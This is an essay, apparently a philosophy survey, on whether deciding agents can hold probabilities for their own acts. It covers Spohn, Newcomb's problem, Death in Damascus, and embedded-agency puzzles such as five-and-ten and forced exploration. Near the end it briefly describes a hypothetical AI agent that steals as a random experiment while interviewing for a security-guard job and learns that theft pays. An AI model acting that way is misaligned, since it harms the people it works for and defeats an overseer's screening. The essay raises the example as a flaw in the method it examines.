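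Spohn introduces the idea with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay you 10,000 dollars if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. At noon you will have no reason to drink, so it seems you can't intend to. Spohn answers that the scientist is asking you to decide before midnight, and that being decided includes refusing to reconsider. Your decision has two effects, the scanner's reading and the drinking. The money is worth more to you than avoiding a few hours of illness, so you should decide to drink, and then do it.

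Spohn represents this with a reflexive decision model, which includes the agent's state of deciding as a cause of her act. He defines this state as the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. In his diagram of Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from this state to the act and another to the prediction. If deciding on one box gives a 0.9 probability of a full box and deciding on both gives 0.1, the expected values of taking one box and both boxes are again 900,000 and 101,000. But the correlation now arises because the prediction is an ordinary effect of the decision.

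Ellery Eells had drawn a similar diagram in 1982 and reached the opposite conclusion. In his version, some unknown factor influences both the prediction and the player's state of deciding, and this state causes her act. Her deciding has no effect on the prediction. She knows what state she is in, so she learns nothing more from her act about the unknown factor, and therefore nothing more about the prediction. Even according to evidential theory, she should then take both boxes.

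Neal requires that nothing the player knows, including any inclination she notices, change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy given her act. He objects that Eells, who assumes that all players are rational, gets probabilities that violate this condition. If Neal is right, Eells has shown how the two theories can agree, but not which one to follow when they conflict.

Spohn explains the difference between the diagrams with three stories about smoking:

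- Smoking causes cancer, so you shouldn't smoke.
- Smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. If you have the desire, you should smoke, because abstaining won't remove the gene. This matches Eells's diagram.
- Smoking is harmless, but the desire to smoke causes cancer by a separate route. Spohn says that you shouldn't have the desire, and hence shouldn't smoke. This matches his own diagram.

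The last story supports him only if you can still avoid the desire, or get rid of it before it does harm. Someone who has wanted to smoke for thirty years gains nothing by abstaining now.

### Recovering the principle

A reflexive model contains act probabilities. The player knows her state of deciding and believes that she acts rationally, so if one act is best, she gives it probability 1, which violates even the weak thesis. Spohn restores his principle by removing from the model the state of deciding, her certainty about it, and the act probabilities that follow from that certainty.

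The act and the prediction still depend on each other, so the smaller diagram needs an arrow between them. Spohn draws it from the act back to the prediction, although arrows normally run forward in time. If he drew it forward, he would have to delete it, because acts have no causes in an ordinary model, and he would lose the information about the common cause of the act and the prediction. He calls the backward arrow a "shadow arrow" because it is what remains of the common cause and doesn't stand for backward causation.

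Spohn defends this direction for the arrow by arguing that the timing of a side effect shouldn't matter. If the state of deciding had affected something later than the act, the arrow would have run forward from the act anyway, and would have survived. In the resulting model, the probability of a full box is 0.9 if the player takes one box and 0.1 if she takes both. The model has no probabilities for the acts themselves, but it contains everything she needs to choose. She can therefore have beliefs about what she will do, as Rabinowicz wanted, but they belong to the reflexive model and don't help determine which act is best.

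### Whether the player had already decided

Eells's reasoning is also a problem for Spohn's own diagram. If the player knows that she has decided on one box, her act gives her no further evidence about the prediction, and she could gain 1,000 by taking both after all. Spohn avoids this problem by removing her knowledge of her state before he compares the acts. That makes sense if she is still settling which state to be in. But she can influence the prediction only if she settles this before the predictor examines her, and in the usual story she starts to deliberate after he has filled the boxes.

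Spohn replies that she may have been committed to one box all along, simply by being rational, and that deliberation reveals this commitment. He compares it to your belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which you probably held before anyone asked. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account, though he thinks it is the only one. The toxin puzzle doesn't have this weakness, because the scientist explicitly asks for an early decision.

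The comparison with polar bears is not convincing, because you can answer the polar bear question at once from what you already know, whereas people think about Newcomb's problem for years and change their minds. Neal objects that Spohn's view contradicts the common-sense idea that we can reconsider an opinion and reach a different one. Spohn himself went from two-boxing to one-boxing. A predictor who examined him in 1990 would have found a firm two-boxer and left the opaque box empty. If Spohn had changed his mind after that and taken only the opaque box, he would have received nothing instead of 1,000 dollars.

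Spohn establishes only that if the player's decision influences the prediction, she should decide on one box. This is a good reason to commit to one box before meeting a predictor. But if she starts thinking about the problem only when the boxes are in front of her, it gives her no reason to leave the 1,000 behind.

Neal describes a case in which even late deliberation can influence the prediction. He argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the player's thoughts in detail. If such a simulation would be conscious, the player can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulated one. If she is the simulation, her choice helps to determine what the predictor puts in the box. Causal theory then recommends taking one box, and this doesn't depend on a hidden earlier decision. Neal recommends taking both boxes if the predictor relies on statistical patterns, and he thinks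 people could build such a predictor today.

### Whether this is still causal decision theory

An obvious objection is that Spohn has become an evidential theorist, since his final model counts the million in favour of taking one box, even though that act doesn't cause it. Spohn answers that taking both boxes can't define causal theory, because Eells's theory also recommends it and philosophers classify that theory as evidential. He also still advises the person with the smoking gene to smoke. He counts a correlation between an act and an outcome only when the agent's decision is their common cause, and every arrow in the reflexive model represents ordinary causation.

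This is a fair defence of the reflexive model, but a weaker defence of the smaller one. Spohn says causal theories aim to make whatever is causally independent of an act probabilistically independent of it too. In the smaller model, the prediction is causally but not probabilistically independent of the act. His theory is causal about decisions, whereas standard causal theory evaluates the acts that are still available. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, would change the concept of causation instead. He proposes that causal beliefs should, by definition, guide the conditional credences that evidential theory uses. Causation itself is then strange in the more supernatural versions of Newcomb's problem, and causal and evidential theory both recommend taking one box.

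A more general threat to the distinction comes from a proof by Allan Gibbard and William Harper. Their causal theory uses the player's credence in statements such as "if I took one box, it would be full". In 2007 Andy Egan argued that agents should instead use the credence they would have in such a statement after learning that they had performed the act. Fusco (2025), in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, shows that this turns causal theory into evidential theory. Let A be taking one box and F a full box. Then

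P(if A, F | A) = P((if A, F) and A) / P(A) = P(F and A) / P(A) = P(F | A)

The middle step works because, when A is true, "if A, F" is true exactly when F is. The player's 0.6 becomes 0.9, so she should take one box. Fusco extends the proof to David Lewis's version of causal theory, in which the conditionals concern chances. Spohn's theory doesn't collapse in this way, because it still leaves out the correlation between smoking and cancer in the story about the gene.

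If conditional credences are basic, as Rabinowicz suggests, a defender of the strong thesis can't avoid the result by objecting that the proof divides by P(A), an act probability. The result then follows without P(A), because the conditional and F have the same truth value given A and so must have the same credence given A. Causal theorists therefore need a reason not to use the credences Egan recommends. Fusco favours denying that people should revise their credences in these conditionals by conditionalization. She compares the conditionals to statements about what might be true, which also seem to call for a different rule.

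## What happens when an agent predicts its own choice

Spohn excluded act probabilities mainly because he thought they play no role in choosing. In Newcomb's problem, this is true for a causal decision theorist, who takes both boxes however likely she thinks she is to do so. Rabinowicz doubts that it is true in general.

He first points out that a useless belief may be harmless, so an agent needn't drop it when she starts to deliberate. This is a good reply to the strong thesis when that thesis is read as a claim about people. It doesn't affect Spohn's rule about models, because a model can leave out a belief that makes no difference to the choice.

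Rabinowicz also suggests that act probabilities can help a person decide which options to consider. Someone choosing among ten flats might reasonably skip one that looks unattractive and that she will almost certainly not rent. But deciding which flats to consider is separate from deciding which one to rent. Skipping improbable options is also risky, because an option she never considers stays improbable even if it is the best one.

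His last answer is more damaging to Spohn. In some problems, an agent's opinion about what she will do affects which act looks best.

### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper described such a problem in 1978. A traveller in Damascus meets Death, who says he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has already predicted which city she will choose and will wait for her there. His predictions are right 90% of the time, whichever city people choose. Surviving is worth 1 to her and dying 0.

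Let p be her credence that she will go to Aleppo. Her credence that Death will be there is then

0.9 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

She can't change Death's prediction, so causal decision theory evaluates both acts with this same number. She survives in Damascus if Death is in Aleppo, and in Aleppo if he is not. Staying is therefore worth 0.1 + 0.8p, and fleeing is worth 0.9 − 0.8p.

| Credence that she will go to Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
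|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

If she is 70% confident that she will go to Aleppo, Damascus looks better, so she leans back towards Damascus. Once that confidence falls below 50%, Aleppo looks better again. If she changes her mind completely each time, she never settles on a city.

Skyrms modelled a more gradual kind of deliberation, which Huttegger (2023) describes in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* as a feedback loop. The agent's act probabilities affect her credences about the world, which affect her expected utilities, which affect her act probabilities. In the simplest version, p changes at a rate proportional to the difference between the two expected utilities. Here that difference is 0.8 − 1.6p, which is positive when p is below 0.5 and negative when p is above it, so p moves to 0.5 and stays there.

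Evidential decision theory compares the cities without using p, her probability of fleeing. Given either choice, she has a 0.1 chance of surviving, so the cities are equally good. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, adds a penalty for fleeing equal to a tenth of the value of survival. Evidential theory then favors staying, worth 0.1, over fleeing, worth 0. For a causal reasoner, the two options are now equally good when p is about 0.44.

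In his 2009 slides, Joyce argues that an agent should act on her expected utilities only when they reflect all her evidence about what her acts would cause, including evidence about what she is likely to do. At p = 0.5, the original traveller has taken that evidence into account and may choose either city. She will regret her choice as soon as she makes it, because she will then expect Death to be waiting in the city she chose. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (2012), Joyce accepts that a rational agent can choose an act she knows she will regret.

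Joyce applies the same rule to a case of Egan's in which the first calculation gives a clear but misleading answer. An assassin is deciding whether to shoot a king. Hitting him is worth 10, missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. In her population, 30% have a brain lesion that would make them miss. Of those with the lesion, 70% shoot, compared with 10% of those without it. Her initial credence that she has the lesion is 0.3, so shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. But if she shoots, the probability that she has the lesion is 0.21 / 0.28 = 0.75. Her credence in the lesion should therefore rise as she becomes more inclined to shoot, and when it reaches 0.5, shooting is worth 0, the same as not shooting.

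Her probability of shooting at that point depends on which conditional probabilities she holds fixed. It is 60% if she keeps the probability of the lesion given each act, and 40% if she keeps the probability of shooting given the lesion or its absence. Joyce prefers the second method but admits that he has no principled argument for it. Both methods make the two acts equally good, so the verdict doesn't depend on which method is right.

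Even an evidential reasoner may need probabilities for her own acts if deliberation changes her probabilities conditional on those acts. In Newcomb's problem, let a be the player's credence that the opaque box is full given that she takes one box, and b the same credence given that she takes both. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000a and taking both is worth 1,000,000b + 1,000, so the values are equal when a exceeds b by 0.001. Eells and Jeffrey thought that as she learns more about her own beliefs and desires, her act becomes weaker evidence about the prediction, so a and b get closer. Skyrms assumed that this happens as she becomes sure of her choice. He found that she could get stuck nearly certain that she will take one box, without ever becoming certain. Huttegger changes one of the assumptions, so that deliberation leads her to take both. Khan shows that, on one plausible way of filling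 in the details, the same method gives no settled answer in Death in Damascus when fleeing has a cost.

### Spohn's possible replies

The traveller's cycle cannot start in Spohn's model. Death's being in Aleppo is an act-dependent event, because its probability is 0.9 if she goes there and 0.1 if she doesn't. If the model gave this event an unconditional probability q, Spohn's formula would yield the probability that she goes to Aleppo, p = (q − 0.1) / 0.8. Since the model leaves out p, it must also leave out q.

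But the causal calculation requires q. Unlike the player in Newcomb's problem, the traveller can't choose without this number, because Aleppo is better if q is below 0.5 and Damascus if it is above. Hájek makes the general point in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* that when an agent's acts are correlated with facts about what those acts would cause, the agent has no causal expected utilities without act probabilities.

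A defender of Spohn could evaluate each city by the probability of survival given that choice, but this is the evidential calculation. The defender could instead use Spohn's original view that acts have no causes in the model. Death's location would then be independent of the act, and the model could contain q, but it would leave out Death's record. If q were 0.4, the model would firmly recommend Aleppo, even though the traveller would expect to meet Death there as soon as she decided to go.

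Spohn told Rabinowicz privately that objections like this treat decision theory as a theory of the process of deliberation. He thought decision theory was entirely inadequate for that purpose and that no adequate theory of the process exists. This is a reasonable answer to someone who wants to explain why people waver, but not to Joyce, who calls talk of deliberation a "crutch" and cares only about the final state, in which the agent's credences and utilities fit together. For the traveller, that state includes an act probability of 0.5. Spohn's claim that act probabilities play no role is therefore false for causal theories like Joyce's, but true for theories that use only fixed probabilities conditional on each act.

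Excluding act-dependent events also creates gaps in the agent's other beliefs, such as the student's credence that she will pass. Hájek points out that the gaps can extend to future acts, which Spohn's later view was meant to exempt. For example, if an agent expects to choose the same dinner next Tuesday as tonight, then on the strong thesis the agent can have no credence about next Tuesday's choice.

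Rabinowicz mentions a harder case devised by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. An absent-minded driver comes to a motorway exit and can't remember whether she has already passed an identical one. To work out what will happen if she drives on, she may need the probability that she would turn off at another exit. But she reasons the same way at every exit, so that probability also applies to the choice she is making now.

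### Other uses for act probabilities

Hájek finds further uses in game theory for an agent's probabilities for her own acts, but some of them don't require a probability for the act she is now choosing. In a correlated equilibrium, players base their choices on signals, as drivers do at traffic lights. The standard definition gives each player probabilities for everyone's acts, including her own. But a driver who sees a green light needs only the probability that the other driver will stop, given that her own light is green. Hájek also cites the "trembling hand" equilibrium, in which each player has a small chance of doing something by mistake. Such a mistake isn't under the player's control, so it isn't an act in Spohn's sense.

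Frank Arntzenius's theory needs act probabilities more directly. Building on Skyrms, he treats the probabilities an agent assigns to her acts at the end of deliberation as her decision. If she ends with a probability of 0.5 for going to Aleppo, that is what she has decided, even though she will go to only one city.

Hájek's more basic point is that credences measure uncertainty, and someone still choosing is uncertain what she will do. A diner choosing a wine can judge that she is more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port, and that either is more likely than a glass of petrol. Hájek also imagines using detailed evidence to form a credence about an unnamed person's choice, then discovering that he is that person. It would be strange if the discovery destroyed the credence. These examples support the view that people have act probabilities, but they don't show that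 the diner should use hers to choose the wine.

In his 2002 article, Joyce argues that beliefs about one's own acts are necessary for agency. To see walking to work as under her control, a person must believe that she will walk if she decides to. Joyce also thinks that she makes the decision by becoming certain that she will make it. Her confidence that she will decide to walk rises as walking comes to look better than driving. This would be wishful thinking if her confidence didn't help to bring the decision about.

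Liu and Price reply that an agent's belief about control is conditional, so she can have it without any credence about what she will decide. Joyce's argument therefore depends on his view that an intention is partly a belief, and a defender of Spohn can reject that view.

Joyce says that reasoning from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this" is always a mistake. His treatment of Death in Damascus is consistent with this, because the traveller uses how likely she is to choose each city only as evidence about where Death is. But in a 2019 note, *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, the philosopher Amanda Askell describes a man called Bob who enjoys defying predictions about himself. If Bob expects to go to a party, he has a reason to stay at home, and his taste isn't obviously irrational.

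### Deciding while certain

Many defenders of Spohn's and Levi's view say that deciding and predicting belong to two standpoints that a person can't occupy at once. Pamela Hieronymi rejects this in *Prediction and Decision*, a draft from April 2026. She agrees that a prediction can't replace a decision, because evidence that you will go for a walk doesn't get you out the door. But she thinks you can be certain what you will decide and still have to decide it.

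In one of her examples, a close friend whom you trust completely tells you that you will adopt a child. You haven't decided, because you don't yet see the reasons for adopting in the way your friend expects you will. As you come to see them that way, you don't need to set the prediction aside, and your confidence in your friend may even grow.

Hieronymi distinguishes being certain about something from being unable to affect it. A person with a genetic condition may be unable to change her 30% chance of developing a fatal illness, so she has nothing to decide even though the outcome is uncertain. An adoption can be certain and still depend on your decision, so you would be making a mistake if you waited for it to happen.

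The example is a strong objection to the weak thesis, which denies that anyone can be certain of a choice she is still making. Levi could answer that if you fully believe you will adopt, not adopting is no longer an option. But you could still refuse if you decided to, and your friend made the prediction because she expects you to weigh the reasons. The example doesn't affect Spohn's rule about models, since the reasons for adopting concern the child and your life, not your friend's forecast.

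### The five-and-ten problem

People can usually evaluate an act that they are sure they won't perform. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), which is about agents that are part of the world they model, explains that this may be harder for artificial agents. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, stands outside its environment, sending actions in and receiving observations back. But a program that is part of the world and knows its own code may be able to work out its next action as it would any other fact.

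In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take 5 dollars or 10 dollars and wants as much money as possible. If it is certain it will take the 5, its probability of taking the 10 is zero, and the usual formula for the probability of an outcome given that it takes the 10 gives 0/0. Treating conditional probabilities as basic, as Rabinowicz suggests, avoids the division by zero. But the agent's other probabilities then don't constrain what it expects from taking the 10, which could be 10 dollars or nothing.

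An agent that reasons by logical proof can go wrong in a more surprising way. In standard logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. If the agent will in fact take the 5, the statement "if I take the 10, I get nothing" is therefore true. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that such statements mislead:

1. It spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y".
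2. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5.
3. Otherwise it takes the 10.

Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". If there is a proof of P, the program will find it, given enough time, and take the $5. The first half of P is then true because the program gets $5, and the second half is true because it doesn't take the $10. So if P is provable, P is true, and the program can prove this. According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. The program therefore proves P and takes the $5. Giving the program more time doesn't help, because it makes this mistake only when it has enough time to find the proof.

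Demski and Garrabrant admit that this program favours the 5, since it takes the 10 only by default. A fairer program would search for proofs from shortest to longest and accept the first it found. It would take the 10 here, but in a world whose behaviour was harder to work out, the misleading proof might be the shortest.

A little uncertainty doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose an agent always takes the left path and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It assigns going right a probability above zero, so the formula gives that option a value. But the agent expects going right to be a disaster, because it would do so only if it were malfunctioning. As in the smoking gene story, it treats the act as a cause of trouble when the act is only a sign of it.

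### Forced exploration

A common remedy is to make the agent occasionally take each action at random. An agent that faces the choice many times will then sometimes take the 10 and learn that it gets 10 dollars. The randomization makes the weak thesis true by design, since no action has probability 0 or 1, but it is incompatible with the strong thesis.

The agent must not know when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest having the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

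An agent that always acts against its own confident predictions can never be both confident and right about its next act. Askell's note describes a similar case, in which a machine predicts people's acts with 99% accuracy as long as they don't see its predictions. Researchers then show a man named Bob the machine's prediction about him. If it gives an act a probability of at least 50%, he doesn't do it, and otherwise he does. The machine can't accurately predict what Bob will do once he sees the prediction, even if it has complete information about him and he follows a fixed rule. Askell, who names Spohn and Levi as defenders of the older thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction, concludes that deliberation limits prediction but doesn't exclude it.

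Random exploration can also teach an agent the wrong lesson. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its code and wants a guard who won't steal. If the agent steals only as a rare random experiment, the interviewer may fail to foresee the theft or may excuse it as a one-off. The agent then learns that stealing is profitable, even though the interviewer would not hire it if stealing were its policy.

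### Where the probabilities for each act come from

Spohn's preferred model handles the five-and-ten problem easily. It gives each act its own probabilities for the outcomes. Taking the 5 yields 5 dollars for certain and taking the 10 yields 10 dollars for certain, so the model recommends the 10. Certainty about the choice can't distort the comparison because the model assigns no probability to either act.

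But someone has to supply those probabilities. A person describing the problem can do so at once because she sees the agent from outside. Demski and Garrabrant argue that separating the agent from the rest of the world in this way already takes most of the effort. The agent itself performs only one of its possible acts, so it never observes what would follow from the others.

Leaving out the act probabilities is also difficult for an agent that knows its own code. Standard probability theory gives probability 1 to every logical truth, including truths about what a particular program will do. To follow Spohn's rule, the agent would have to keep such conclusions out of its decision model, along with any belief from which it could derive them. This is a gap in Spohn's proposal if it is used as a remedy for embedded agents, but it isn't an error in his argument, because he was describing rational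 choice and not designing a program.

Users of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, have connected Spohn's work with this problem. A post there, *Reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem*, calls a decision theory "reflexive" if it lets an agent use information about its own future decisions when making them, and reports that no such theory is generally accepted. Users have repeated Spohn's 1977 arguments and compared his later reflexive models with Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, which also adds the agent's process of deciding to a causal diagram.

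Some recent formal work takes the opposite approach to Spohn's and gives agents probabilities for their own acts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory of AIXI to agents that predict their own actions and observations. These agents are uncertain about themselves as well as about the rest of the world. When several of them interact, each can use its predictions of itself to reason about others that run similar algorithms. The paper shows that this lets them cooperate in ways that agents who model themselves as separate from the world can't.

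Act probabilities are useful to these agents because an agent's own behavior is evidence about what similar agents will do. Uncertainty about its own actions also keeps an agent from dividing by zero when it conditions on one of them. But the cosmic-ray example shows that an agent can be uncertain about what it will do and still have the wrong expectations about the alternatives. The strongest results also concern idealized agents, and AIXI itself cannot be computed.
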